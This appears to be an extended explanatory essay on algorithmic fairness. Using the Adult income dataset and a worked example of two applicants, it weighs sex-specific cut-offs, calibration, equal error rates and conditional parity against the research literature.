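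The paper's central result is that some set of calibrated scores will produce given labels at a common cut-off if, within each group, the share of high earners is at least the cut-off among the selected and below it among the rejected. The proof gives everyone selected from a group the same score, equal to the group's precision, and gives everyone rejected from that group a different shared score. A second step looks for more detailed scores that stay as close as possible to the original ones.

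The example can meet the test if everyone scoring 0.7 or above is selected, along with about 30 of the 200 men and 126 of the 170 women scoring 0.4, chosen by lottery. Both sexes then have a true positive rate of 62% and a false positive rate of 11.4%, and accuracy is 81.8%. Precision is 73% for men and 55% for women, both above 50%.

Making this selection with a cut-off of 0.5 for everyone requires coarser scores. The 126 women chosen by lottery need a score of at least 0.5, but only 40% of them are high earners. Pooling them with all 50 women at 0.7 and seven of those at 0.9 makes a group of 183 in which just over half are high earners, so all of them can be given a score of 0.5. That score is calibrated, but it hides the fact that some of these women are much more likely than others to be high earners.

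The method gives up detail in the scores and needs a lottery. It also leaves precision unequal, and selection rates still differ, at 28% for men and 21% for women. The error rates also stop being equal if the lender changes its cut-off. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar can keep them equal across a range of cut-offs by allowing no scores inside that range, but this removes more detail from the scores and makes it harder to find any solution.

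The same test applies to equal selection rates. Of the 250 women the offset selects, 52% are high earners, which is just above a shared cut-off of 0.5. Scoring these women 0.52 and the other 750 women 0.068 would keep the scores calibrated and produce the offset's labels without a separate cut-off. On Adult, this would fail at a selection rate of 25%, because the women's precision could not exceed 44%, which is below the cut-off.

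In experiments, Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar removed the racial gap in COMPAS error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. They also simulated a lender using a national survey with more than 1,800 features, and compared applicants with more and less education. In this simulation they equalised only the true positive rates, meaning the share of creditworthy applicants who got loans. The rates went from 79.5% for the more educated and 66.1% for the less educated to 72.7% for both, and the lender's loss rose by about 3%. Deleting the sensitive features instead lowered both rates, to 60.3% and 51.8%, and led to a larger loss.

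### Later work

Equal precision can also be achieved, but it widens the gap between the groups' selection rates. In *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, Benger and Ligett (2026) look for labels that mean the same thing in both groups, so that the share of high earners among those selected is the same for each group, as is the share among those rejected. Their algorithm finds the most accurate labels of this kind, which usually require random decisions as well as a cut-off for at least one group. They tested it by sex on Californian income data from the modern successor to Adult. Over 100 splits, accuracy was 81.67%, compared with 81.90% without the requirement, and both shares matched across the groups to within half a percentage point on average.

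That is a small loss of accuracy, but the method does not narrow the gap in selection rates. If *v* is the common share of high earners among the selected and *u* the common share among the rejected, their formulas imply that

*q*<sub>m</sub> − *q*<sub>w</sub> = (*r*<sub>m</sub> − *r*<sub>w</sub>) / (*v* − *u*)

Since *v* − *u* is less than 1 for any imperfect classifier, the gap in selection rates must exceed the gap in base rates. One achievable pair in the example is 66% and 15%, which requires selecting 35% of men and 6% of women. A user who wants the labels to mean the same for both sexes would have to move away from equal selection rates.

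Benger and Ligett showed in 2025 that when a person's group can be determined from the data, the trade-off between calibration and equal error rates is a convex curve, so the first small concession on one side brings the largest improvement on the other. When the group can't be fully determined, complete calibration within each group may be impossible, which is another argument against deleting the sex column. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites a 2023 empirical study which found that tolerating small violations can make several criteria achievable at once, especially with better models. This is consistent with the approximate theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, which leaves open that a small tolerance may help on a particular dataset.

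The conflict may also depend on the form of the prediction. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* extends the criteria to non-binary outcomes, such as income in dollars, and finds that the impossibility holds under some conditions but has counterexamples under others. Those counterexamples don't apply to a classifier that predicts only whether income is above $50,000.

*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) assumes that people can respond to the rule used to judge them. It builds partly on a 2020 result by Jung and colleagues about people deciding whether to obey a law. If the evidence about behaviour has the same distribution in both groups, the rule that maximises compliance gives them equal error rates. Income is less obviously a choice than obeying a law, so the result is harder to apply to Anna.

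Stewart and colleagues showed in 2024 that equal error rates conflict even with a weaker form of calibration. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites this result, then moves from particular combinations of criteria to finite checklists of any length. It recovers the earlier impossibility results as the checklist grows.

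## Should the whole gap be removed?

An offset changes the labels but not the incomes. Equal selection rates can still matter, because a lender or an employer may act on the label. But anyone who wants equal rates has to explain why women should be labelled high-income as often as men when they have high incomes about a third as often.

A user could aim for less than full equality. In the five-score example, the classifier selects 25% of men and 8% of women, a ratio of 0.32, while the ratio of the base rates is 0.55. A user who objects only to the part of the gap that the cut-off added could raise the women's rate to 13.8%, which restores the ratio in the data and means selecting just 58 more women. Raising the rate to 25% departs from the recorded difference in incomes and needs a separate argument.

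Equal treatment is one possible goal, but it is different from equal outcomes. In a paper included in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), Mougan, State and colleagues argue that one can occur without the other, so equal selection rates are a poor measure of equal treatment. For instance, relabelling women at random equalises the rates without treating similar people alike.

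### Differences that hours might explain

Women in the Adult data work 36.4 paid hours a week on average, and men 42.4. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, argue that a correction which ignores this favours women over men with the same hours, and they call the result reverse discrimination. (Their table also gives 10.9 and 30.4 as average incomes in thousands of dollars. Those are really the percentages of women and men with high incomes, but the argument survives the slip.)

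They split a gap into a part that another fact explains and a part that it doesn't. An invented example shows how, using the earlier base rates of 30% and 11%.

| Weekly hours | Men | High earners among the men | Women | High earners among the women | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 300 | 27 (9%) | 600 | 42 (7%) | 8% |
| Longer | 700 | 273 (39%) | 400 | 68 (17%) | 28% |
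| Total | 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 1,000 | 110 (11%) | |

Now suppose that everyone with the same hours had the same chance of a high income, equal to the average in the last column. The overall rates would be

- men: 0.3 × 8% + 0.7 × 28% = 22%
- women: 0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 28% = 16%

Hours therefore explain 6 points of the 19-point gap and leave 13 unexplained. In general, if *m*<sub>i</sub> and *w*<sub>i</sub> are the shares of men and women in hours band *i*, and *a*<sub>i</sub> is the average rate there,

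explained difference = Σ (*m*<sub>i</sub> − *w*<sub>i</sub>) × *a*<sub>i</sub>

The answer depends heavily on the choice of common rate. Hours would explain 9 points of the gap with the men's rates, but only 3 with the women's. Žliobaitė and colleagues use the midpoint of the two rates because they assume that past bias helped about as many men as it hurt women. They reject using each band's combined rate because a band full of women would then get a low rate, and the bias would move from sex to hours.

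Closing the whole gap here requires the user to select some women more often than men with matching hours. Suppose a classifier selects 8% of the men with shorter hours and 28% of those with longer hours, which is 22% of all men. At those rates it would select less than 22% of women, because more of them work shorter hours. Reaching 22% would require higher rates for women, such as 11% of those with shorter hours and 38.5% of those with longer hours.

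In autumn 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women. Department by department, however, there was a small bias in favour of women. Their overall admission rate was lower because they had applied more often to departments that were hard for anyone to enter.

Žliobaitė and colleagues tested each of the other columns as an explanation for the gap between the sexes in a sample of 15,696 people from Adult. Race explained none of the gap, hours and age explained some of it, and position in the household explained a lot. When they closed the whole gap with two older methods, men were worse off than comparable women by their measure. This effect was clear when marital status was the explanation and smaller for hours and age. The argument from hours therefore supports leaving only part of the Adult gap in place.

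Calling a gap "unexplained" is also a weaker claim than calling it "discriminatory". The 13 points in the example could shrink if the table also accounted for age, or grow if it accounted for something on which women do better.

### Removing only the unexplained part

Žliobaitė and colleagues assume that a biased decision-maker scored each candidate on merit, added *b* for a man or subtracted *b* for a woman, and then applied a cut-off. If an employer had decided this way, shifting the scores back by *b* would undo the bias exactly. Men's and women's selection rates would still differ if their qualifications did, so the offset needed to equalise the rates would generally not be *b*. Adult fits this model badly because no single decision-maker set the incomes in it.

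Žliobaitė and colleagues correct the training data separately within each band, by relabelling borderline people or by deleting and duplicating their records. This brought the unexplained part of the Adult gap close to zero for nearly every choice of explanatory variable, and accuracy fell by at most five points. One offset per sex could produce the overall rates of 22% and 16%, but it would not generally equalise the rates for men and women who work the same hours. A user who prefers offsets could set a different pair for each hours band. Žliobaitė and colleagues tried sex-specific cut-offs within bands and got worse results, which they blamed on the decision tree's coarse scores.

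Komiyama and Shimao (2017), in *Two-stage Algorithm for Fairness-aware Machine Learning*, adjust the features instead. They first use sex to predict each ordinary feature and keep only the remainder. When sex is recorded as two categories, this remainder is essentially the difference between a person's feature value and the average for their sex. They then train a linear model on the remainders and any explanatory features, which they leave unadjusted.

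A woman and a man who both work 40 hours a week can be treated differently. If hours are an ordinary feature, she counts as 3.6 hours above the women's average and he counts as 2.4 hours below the men's, which gives her a six-hour advantage. If hours are explanatory, both count as 40.

On Adult, the method raised the selection-rate ratio from 0.30 to 0.83 and lowered accuracy from 84% to 82%. That result doesn't test the argument from hours, because Komiyama and Shimao gave Adult no explanatory features. They tested explanatory features on crime rates in US communities, which they split into two groups by the size of the black population. Adjusting every feature cut the gap between the groups' average predicted crime rates from 0.22 to 0.02. When they instead treated the shares of divorced women and recent immigrants as explanatory, predictions improved but the gap rose to 0.12. That choice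 restores about half the original gap, and they don't explain why divorce should justify a higher predicted crime rate for communities with more black residents.

### Which facts may count as explanations?

The condition behind these methods is conditional parity. It requires equal selection rates for women and men who are alike in certain permitted variables, meaning facts that the user accepts as good reasons for a difference. In symbols, for every value *z* of those variables,

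P(selected | woman, *z*) = P(selected | man, *z*)

The requirement becomes less demanding as more variables are permitted. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) points out that with no permitted variables it is ordinary equality of rates, while with every variable permitted it amounts to ignoring the protected trait. People can therefore shorten or lengthen the list depending on whether they want to remove a gap or keep it.

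Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed a rule of this kind as an improvement on full independence. In his main example, once a bank knows an applicant's income and a few other permitted facts, race should make no further difference to its lending decision. One critic replied that a good classifier already ignores race if it adds no information beyond income, and that if race does add information, the rule discards it. Armstrong answered that it is hard to prove to outsiders that a complicated classifier is accurate, and much easier to show them that no racial difference remains at a given income.

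He also conceded that when many variables are permitted, a flexible classifier can predict race from them, which makes the test nearly meaningless. The same would happen in Adult if the permitted variables included position in the household.

Other critics thought fairness had no place in the statistics. They wanted the bank to estimate risk as accurately as it could and then openly subsidise the borrowers it wished to help. This is a good objection to distorting scores, but applying sex-specific cut-offs to unaltered scores largely answers it.

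The hardest question was what makes a variable permissible. Armstrong thought this was mainly a social, public relations or legal matter. Žliobaitė and colleagues similarly leave it to the law or to experts, and write that there is "no objective truth" about it. They doubt that being a husband or a wife can explain anything, because these words are so close to sex, but they find it perfectly reasonable for working hours to affect income. They are less consistent about occupation, which they list in one place among the columns only weakly related to sex and leave out of an analysis in another because it is exceptionally closely related.

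Even the use of working hours to justify part of the gap can be challenged. In CDEI's example, an invented company wants to market a premium credit card to high earners. CDEI treated hours as a legitimate reason to target women less often, but warned that women's hours may reflect social pressure to stay at home and raise children. A woman who works 25 paid hours because nobody else will look after her children hasn't chosen a lower income in the way that a man who wants more free time has. Occupation raises the same difficulty if employers steered women away from better-paid jobs, and so does marriage if couples expect the wife to give up work.

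The data can't settle whether the whole gap should be removed. Women in one country might freely choose shorter hours, while employers in another refuse to give them longer ones. Both countries could produce exactly the table above, with the same 6 points explained. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) argues more generally that criteria based only on observed features, predictions and outcomes can't conclusively settle questions of fairness. In *Causal Modeling-Based Discrimination Discovery and Removal*, Zhang, Wu and Wu draw a diagram of what causes what and measure the effect of sex along separate paths, such as one that runs through hours. This makes the assumptions explicit, but somebody must still decide which paths are acceptable.

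Whether to remove the whole gap is a moral decision. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) says that the mathematical relation can't justify the choice of variables, and that those variables may themselves carry past unfairness. An interested party can also exploit the choice. According to *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), New York's guidance lets insurers choose whether to test for group differences with or without control variables. The paper proposes fixing the list of legitimate factors in advance, which at least stops an insurer from searching for a list that makes its gap disappear.

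An unjust difference in working hours doesn't automatically make equal selection the right remedy, though. If a woman's income is too low to cover the repayments on a loan, approving her because that low income is unfair may leave her with a debt she can't pay. The injustice is a better reason for equal selection rates when the label leads to something that helps whoever receives it, such as an invitation to apply for a better job.

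### What is the label supposed to measure?

Everything so far takes the recorded incomes as the standard of a correct label. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe three situations in which training on the recorded labels leads to trouble:

1. An employment bureau learns from past hiring in which companies favoured white men for senior posts.
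2. Different interviewers answer vague questions differently, so that patients in one town look more anxious than patients elsewhere.
3. A bank uses ethnicity as a stand-in for something it can't observe, such as whether an applicant's family would help with the mortgage.

In the first two, the labels are partly somebody's opinion. Adult's labels record income. Apart from errors in reporting, a woman recorded below $50,000 really did have an income below $50,000, even if her employer underpaid her because of her sex, so classifying her as a high earner doesn't correct a mistaken label.

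But a correct record of income may be a poor guide to other things, such as skill. Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, argues that accuracy is always relative to the outcome a developer chose to predict, which usually stands in for what the user cares about. For example, an employer might use income to judge skill. If a woman earns $48,000 for work worth $52,000, the label "lower earner" is correct about her income but understates her skill. Lowering the cut-off for women could then make the employer's decisions more accurate, even though every test on Adult shows a loss of accuracy.

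Judging decisions by income labels can make a change look worse or better than it is for a lender who cares about repayment. In the five-score example, selecting the 170 women at 0.4 loses 34 correct labels, because only 68 of them are high earners. If 119 of the 170 would repay, approving them gives 119 right decisions and 51 wrong ones, while refusing them gives the reverse. Approval therefore gains 68 right decisions. If only 51 would repay, approval loses 68 right decisions, twice the loss measured by income labels.

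A poor measure does not by itself justify a correction by sex. If 70% of the men at 0.4 would also repay, the lender should approve all 200 of them, and the selection rates become 45% for men and 25% for women. Income is then a bad proxy for everyone, and the remedy is to predict repayment. Accuracy on incomes overstates the loss from lowering the cut-off for women alone only if women do better on the real goal than their income scores suggest. It is not enough that income is a noisy measure. The Adult dataset has no column for repayment or skill, so nobody can use it to check this.

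Cofone goes further and denies that there is any general trade-off between fairness and accuracy. He is right that a loss measured on the wrong outcome proves little, but when income is itself the outcome that matters, the loss is real. An advertiser of expensive watches who equalises selection rates will reach fewer people able to buy one, even if the distribution of incomes is unjust. Cofone also says that criteria built from accuracy measures, such as equal true positive rates, can't conflict with accuracy, but equalising those rates in the five-score example lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 82.3%.

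### The case for equal error rates

Some researchers accept the recorded incomes and conclude that equal selection rates are the wrong goal. Souverain, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) came to this view partly by accident in *Implementing Fairness in AI Classification*. Their software package, FairDream, retrains a model with a heavier penalty for mistakes about people in a disadvantaged group. When they set it to equalise selection rates on Adult, it nearly equalised the error rates instead.

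Their main test compared people aged 17 to 29 with people aged 29 to 37.

| | Younger, before | Older, before | Younger, after | Older, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 12% | 66% | 16% | 59% |
| True positive rate | 68% | 90% | 89% | 88% |
| False positive rate | 2% | 20% | 3% | 4% |

The explanation lies in the penalty. A heavier weight on mistakes about younger people rewards the model for getting their labels right, and it never rewards the model for calling a lower earner a high earner. The younger group's selection rate therefore ended close to its base rate of 15%. The older group's fell to 59%, a little below its base rate of 65%, so the two stayed far apart. (Those base rates are much higher than the 4% and 24% that Souverain and colleagues report for the same ages in the whole file, so the test group wasn't representative.)

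They defend this outcome by arguing that anyone who expects equal selection rates from groups with such different incomes is neglecting the base rates, a well-known mistake in reasoning about probability. Labelling more younger people as high earners than there are can only add false positives, which can hurt the people who receive them, for instance through a loan they can't repay. They add that changing labels is an inefficient way to change incomes.

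The first point is weaker than it looks, because base-rate neglect is a factual mistake, and a bank that deliberately lends to women and men at equal rates needn't believe anything false about their incomes. The point about harm is stronger, but it depends on what the classification is used for, since a mistaken loan can ruin somebody and a mistaken advertisement only wastes a few seconds of their time.

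Their experiment with sex is also weaker evidence against equal selection rates than it appears. The original random forest identified 80% of the high-earning men and 18% of the high-earning women. After FairDream's correction, the figures were 76% and 83%, although the false positive rates still differed, at 22% for men and 13% for women. The rival method, GridSearch, aimed at equal selection rates and labelled every woman a high earner. But Fish and colleagues nearly equalised the rates and kept most of the accuracy by moving the women's cut-off, so the failure is specific to GridSearch.

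Equal error rates are a special case of conditional parity in which actual income is the only permitted variable. Among high earners, women and men must have the same chance of being labelled high-income, and the same must hold among everyone else. Choosing this criterion therefore means accepting the difference in incomes between women and men as a sufficient reason for a difference in labels. It removes the need to argue about whether hours or occupation may count, because it allows all their effects on income, including any that came from discrimination.

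Souverain and colleagues would reserve equal error rates for labels that record facts. They contrast Adult with the German credit data, where the labels "good risk" and "bad risk" are judgements. If the people who made those judgements underrated women, a classifier with equal error rates would repeat the mistake. There, they accept equal selection rates as a possible goal, provided that somebody checks the consequences for the people relabelled. By this test, Adult's label is factual when the question is who has a high income. If a lender treats it as a verdict on who deserves credit, it becomes a judgement, and the defence of equal error rates as faithful to the facts no longer covers that use.

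## Is it fair to hold women and men to different cut-offs?

David, a hypothetical man in the five-score example, has the same score as Anna, 0.4. With a cut-off of 0.35 for women and 0.5 for men, the classifier selects her and rejects him. Even if the user has good reasons for narrowing the gap between the sexes, David can ask why he should be rejected when his score gives as much reason to expect a high income as hers.

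### Equal evidence, different labels

David's complaint rests on the rule that people with equal evidence in their favour should get equal treatment. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel defend a single cut-off partly on this ground, since it judges everyone by the same standard. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) argues that a procedure can be unfair to individuals because of their group only if their membership of it causes or explains how they are treated. David's rejection meets that condition, because a woman with his score would have been accepted. Hedden says only that different cut-offs might be unfair.

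In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen discusses a related test by the philosopher Robert Long, which says that people can complain about an inequality between groups only if it gives them a reason to wish they had belonged to the other group. Long used the test to dismiss complaints about unequal false positive rates in COMPAS, because a black defendant wrongly rated as dangerous would have received the same rating if he had been white and otherwise identical. David, however, does have a reason to wish he were a woman with a score of 0.4. His complaint may still fail, but Long's test gives no reason to dismiss it.

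The strength of the complaint depends partly on how the model treats sex. Suppose a logistic regression subtracts 0.62 from every woman's log-odds because women in the records earn less. A woman with David's schooling, job and hours would score about 0.26, below the women's cut-off of 0.35, so she would be excluded too. A man with Anna's schooling, job and hours would score about 0.55, which is above the men's cut-off, so he would be included. In this model, the two cut-offs exactly cancel the deduction for being a woman, so people who differ only in sex get the same label. Anna is included and David is not because her schooling, job and hours predict a higher income than his.

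That defence fails if the offset is larger than the model's own deduction, or if the model makes no deduction. Cancelling the deduction also presumably makes the scores less accurate.

### What a score of 0.4 can settle

*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) separates what a score gives us reason to believe from what we should do about it. In one example, a pediatrician recommends rabies treatment for a baby after a bat got into the house. The baby almost certainly doesn't have rabies, but an untreated case would be fatal. In another, a juror is 75% sure that John punched Bill. She should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one, where wrongly blaming him is about as bad as wrongly clearing him.

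So equal scores require equal decisions only if mistakes matter equally. Selecting someone at 0.4 makes sense when

0.4 × harm of missing a high earner ≥ 0.6 × harm of selecting a lower earner

which means that missing a high earner must be at least 1.5 times as bad as selecting a lower earner. Selecting Anna and rejecting David is consistent only if this ratio is at least 1.5 for women and at most 1.5 for men.

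Different cut-offs may sometimes be fair. If employers already show their best-paid vacancies mainly to men, a qualified woman who misses an advertisement may be less likely than a qualified man to hear of the job some other way. A seller of expensive watches has no such reason to use different cut-offs, because a missed sale costs the seller the same whether the customer is a woman or a man.

Hellman would rather let the model use a protected trait to determine how much weight to give other facts than use her distinction to defend different cut-offs. One of her examples is software that looks for fake profiles on a social network. An unusual name is a warning sign among people of European descent, but such names are common in Native American cultures that value unique names. A model that accounts for this difference makes fewer mistakes about both groups. This remedy improves the scores,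 but it wouldn't make women's and men's selection rates equal when their incomes differ.

### One cut-off for one purpose

The main argument for a single cut-off is that separate ones make the decision serve its purpose less well. Suppose the user sets the cut-off at the score where the expected benefit of selecting someone equals the expected harm, so that the people worth selecting are those above it. Lowering the cut-off for women then adds women whose selection does more harm than good on average, and raising it for men excludes men who were worth selecting.

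Corbett-Davies and Goel link this to the economist Gary Becker's idea of taste-based discrimination, in which a decision-maker gives up some benefit to avoid dealing with certain people. Becker counted decisions made out of ignorance as well as prejudice. By this standard, a lender who turns away profitable male borrowers to equalise the rates discriminates against men, whatever the motive.

The argument assumes that scores are accurate and that the harms and benefits of a decision are the same for everyone. Corbett-Davies and Goel list several cases where the second assumption may fail or a single cut-off may not be best. Detaining a black defendant might do more social harm than detaining a white one. A cautious decision-maker might treat groups differently if predictions about one are less certain. When there isn't enough money for every qualified borrower, policymakers might give some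 groups priority. Decisions can also affect other people, as when a diverse student body benefits everyone in a class.

These exceptions can justify different cut-offs, but those cut-offs won't necessarily select women and men at equal rates. If missing a high-earning woman were 1.2 times as bad as selecting a lower-earning one, the women's cut-off would be 1/2.2, or about 0.45, and Anna would still be rejected.

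Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, show how a user might weigh equality against another goal. They simulated a city where 5,000 black and 5,000 white residents had court dates. Missing a court date can lead to arrest and jail, and the city had $10,000 for free rides to court. Black residents lived farther away on average, so their rides cost more. Spending the money to get as many extra people to court as possible produced 730 more appearances, with about 30% of the rides going to black residents. Giving black residents half the rides produced 710 more appearances. The researchers say neither choice is the correct one, because the answer depends on how much a more equal distribution is worth.

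An equal split may be easy to defend if it means 20 fewer appearances out of 730, but would be much harder to defend if it meant 400 fewer. The 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* also recommends choosing policies by their consequences. In its example of college admissions, enforcing several popular fairness criteria can produce a class that is less diverse and less prepared than one chosen explicitly for diversity and preparation. A user who follows this advice could still set different cut-offs for women and men, but would have to name the benefit and compare it with the harm.

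A single cut-off also implies a judgement about how much each person's welfare counts. Hu and Chen imagine a planner who hands out loans to maximise a weighted sum of people's welfare, and ask which weights would reproduce a classifier's decisions. If a loan helps poorer people more, a planner who treats equal scores equally must give richer people's welfare more weight. For example, if a loan is worth twice as much to Anna as to David, giving them equal priority means valuing each unit of her welfare half as much as each unit of his.

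This argument rebuts the view that a single cut-off is neutral. It gives weaker support to an offset by sex, because it is based on need, and David may be poorer than Anna.

### Fair procedures with unequal results

Some people defend offsets because they think unequal selection rates are unfair in themselves. Hedden's main argument targets claims of this kind. He imagines that each person is given a random coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then sent at random to one of two rooms. An algorithm reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above 0.5.

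| Room | Chance of heads | People | Prediction | Coins that land heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 12 | heads | 9 |
| A | 0.125 | 8 | tails | 1 |
| B | 0.6 | 10 | heads | 6 |
| B | 0.4 | 10 | tails | 4 |

The algorithm ignores the rooms and uses the best possible evidence, so it seems perfectly fair. Half the coins in each room land heads, yet the algorithm predicts heads for 60% of room A and 50% of room B. Its error rates and precision also differ between the rooms. Of the 11 statistical criteria that Hedden considers, the algorithm satisfies only calibration within each group. He concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness.

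Equalising the two selection rates would mean predicting heads for two people in room B whose coins will probably land tails, or predicting tails for two people in room A whose coins will probably land heads. It is hard to see what unfairness this would correct.

Sex differs from a randomly assigned room. Hedden grants that his rooms have no history of oppression and don't influence how the coins land, but replies that a single fair counterexample is enough to show that a criterion isn't always necessary. A response summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute accepts this but argues that the example doesn't apply to most automated decision systems in use today, so some criteria might still be necessary for those systems. Both positions can be right, because a criterion that fairness doesn't require in every case may still be required in a particular lender's case.

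Hedden's argument also applies mainly to predictions. He thinks that a fair prediction can contribute to an unjust decision, and that the best remedy may then be to change the decision, for example by using different cut-offs for different groups. So he rejects the claim that unequal selection rates make a classifier unfair, but leaves open whether a user should set different cut-offs to reduce an injustice elsewhere.

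Lippert-Rasmussen goes further and doubts that even calibration is necessary. In his example, 500 men and 500 women apply for a job. Past discrimination has kept women from gaining experience, so 180 of the men are qualified but only 20 of the women. For each sex, a hiring committee correctly judges 90% of the qualified applicants and 90% of the unqualified ones.

The committee approves 194 men, of whom 162 are qualified, and 66 women, of whom 18 are qualified. So 84% of the approved men are qualified, compared with 27% of the approved women. Lippert-Rasmussen calls this a lack of calibration, although in the terms used here it is a difference in precision. Yet the committee would have judged each applicant the same way if the applicant had been of the other sex, and he thinks most people would see no unfair bias. He sees no good reason to judge algorithms by a different standard.

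This weakens the objection that sex-specific cut-offs are unfair because the label "high earner" is less reliable for women. But it doesn't support equal selection rates. The committee approves 39% of the men and 13% of the women. Matching the men's rate would require approving 128 more women, but only two of the women it rejected are qualified.

Lippert-Rasmussen also imagines a rule that gives every man five extra points, which would bring the two precision figures closer together. He finds it absurd that men could still complain of bias while receiving such a bonus. An offset gives the bonus to women, so its defenders need to explain why that is different. The most promising explanation is that past discrimination held women back. Lippert-Rasmussen argues only that corrections aimed at equal error rates can serve fairness in principle, not that they are justified once other concerns are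 considered.

Hellman proposes a warning sign instead of a requirement. She compares the false positive rate with the false negative rate, the share of actual high earners whom the classifier misses. If the balance between the two rates differs by group, the data may be biased or the algorithm may be adding to an earlier injustice. The figures for the five-score example are as follows.

| | False positive rate | False negative rate | First divided by second |
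|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 8.8% | 41.6% | 0.21 |
| Women, before correction | 2.2% | 65.7% | 0.03 |
| Women, after correction | 14.7% | 28.2% | 0.52 |

Before the correction, mistakes about women are far more likely to be missed high earners. Equalising the selection rates reverses the imbalance. By Hellman's measure, the original classifier warrants investigation, but fully equalising the rates overcorrects.

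### When scores understate one sex

An offset is easiest to defend when the scores are known to be wrong about one sex. For example, women in Broward County with a COMPAS risk score of seven reoffended less than 50% of the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. Across the scale, women reoffended about as often as men who scored roughly two points lower. Using the same cut-off for both sexes would therefore mean detaining some women while releasing men who were more likely to reoffend.

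Subtracting two points from women's scores would roughly correct this. Although the adjustment treats the sexes differently, it treats people with the same risk alike, so it satisfies the principle behind David's complaint. Corbett-Davies and Goel favour taking sex into account when estimating risk, and note that Wisconsin uses separate tools for women and men.

The same reasoning can count against an offset for women when the score is meant to predict income. If women earn less than men with the same schooling, job and hours, a model that ignores sex will overstate women's chances of a high income, and correcting that error would mean lowering their scores. The argument supports raising women's scores only if the user cares about something that income understates for women, such as skill.

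Even then, the size of the correction has to be based on evidence about the error. Suppose a lender finds that women at each score repay as often as men whose scores are 0.05 higher. An offset of 0.05 would correct the error, but in the five-score example it would change nobody's label, because Anna would still be below 0.5. Equalising the rates needs an offset of at least 0.10, and the lender's evidence justifies only 0.05.

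### Sex as a guide to disadvantage

If different cut-offs are meant to make up for disadvantage, sex is a crude guide to who has been disadvantaged. Anna may have had every opportunity, while David may have turned down promotions to look after a sick parent. A constant offset helps all women equally and doesn't help any men, whatever their circumstances.

The benefits also go to a narrow group of women. In the five-score example, the 170 women who score 0.4 gain a favourable label. The 80 with higher scores would have received one anyway, and the other 750, who include nearly all the women with the poorest prospects, gain nothing. A programme for women held back by discrimination would probably not select them by how close they came to being classified as high earners.

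Defenders can reply that every classifier scores people by averages. Anna's score of 0.4 describes people who share her recorded facts, and some of them are very unlike her. That is true, but the facts behind the score at least help to predict income. If sex is used to measure disadvantage, it likewise has to measure it well.

A better reply is that the data may contain nothing more precise. The Adult data have no column for caring duties or past discrimination, so a user who wanted to help people affected by either couldn't identify them. A lender that can ask applicants about these things has less excuse for relying on sex, but the answers might be hard to check, and some applicants would reasonably object to the questions.

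An employer might instead use an offset to get more women into senior jobs, perhaps to change what younger women expect of their own careers. It would then need to show that selecting more women will have the effect it hopes for, but not that each woman it selects has suffered a disadvantage.

### Cut-offs that people can inspect

Sex-specific cut-offs have the advantage that anyone can understand them. A lender can publish the numbers 0.35 and 0.5, and critics can work out who gains and who loses. A sex-blind method may instead reweight hundreds of features to reach the same goal, as in the simulation where women with short hair lost out.

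Publishing the cut-offs also makes it clearer who is responsible. Estimating Anna's income is a technical task, but deciding how much to favour her is a political or managerial choice. Hiding the preference in the training process leaves that choice to engineers. If the preference is in the cut-offs instead, the people who answer for the policy can set it, explain it and remove it without retraining the model.

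Openness also has risks. In the example, the label is right for 76% of selected men but only 52% of selected women. People who know this may start to doubt every selected woman, including those who scored 0.9. Hellman describes a similar problem with an exam that gives some men better marks than they deserve, so that a well-prepared man can no longer distinguish himself from men who know less. A lender can reduce this problem by passing on the unaltered scores, but an employer's staff will usually see only who got the job.

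Another safeguard is that people keep their order within each sex, so no woman loses her place to a woman with a lower score, and the same holds among men. David can fairly object that this protects him only from other men.

Lotteries weaken even this protection. *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) examines a credit example that uses race-specific cut-offs and lotteries to equalise error rates. A white applicant with a credit score of 25 has the same 50% chance of a loan as one with 49.5, despite being 6.6 times as likely to default. At 24.5 the chance drops to zero, although the risk of default is almost the same as at 25. Some black applicants have a 97.2% chance, which no white applicant can get.

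Small and colleagues replace these steps with curves, so that a person's chance rises gradually with their score. Equal selection rates need a lottery only among people with tied scores, so the problem is usually smaller. The sudden change at the cut-off remains, but a single cut-off for everyone has the same fault.

### Raising women's rate or lowering men's

Both corrections in the five-score example equalise the selection rates, but they affect people differently. Raising women's rate to 25% gives 170 women a favourable label and changes no man's label. Lowering men's rate to 8% takes the favourable label away from 170 men, 119 of whom really are high earners, and gives no woman a favourable label.

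Philosophers call the complaint against the second correction the levelling-down objection. If equality is valuable in itself, making some people worse off is an improvement in one respect even when it benefits nobody, and many people find this hard to believe. Someone who cares about equality can answer that the loss of benefits outweighs the gain in equality, but that answer also counts against lowering men's rate.

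The objection is much weaker when people compete. If the label puts applicants at the front of a queue for jobs, removing it from men still harms those men, but it improves women's chances even though no woman's label changes.

Competition for loans also makes it harder to raise women's rate without harming men. To equalise the rates, a lender with money for only 330 loans has to approve 85 women who score 0.4 and reject 85 men who score 0.7. About 60 of those men are high earners, compared with 34 of the women who replace them. The rejected men have a stronger complaint than David, because they would otherwise have received the loans that go to women with lower scores.

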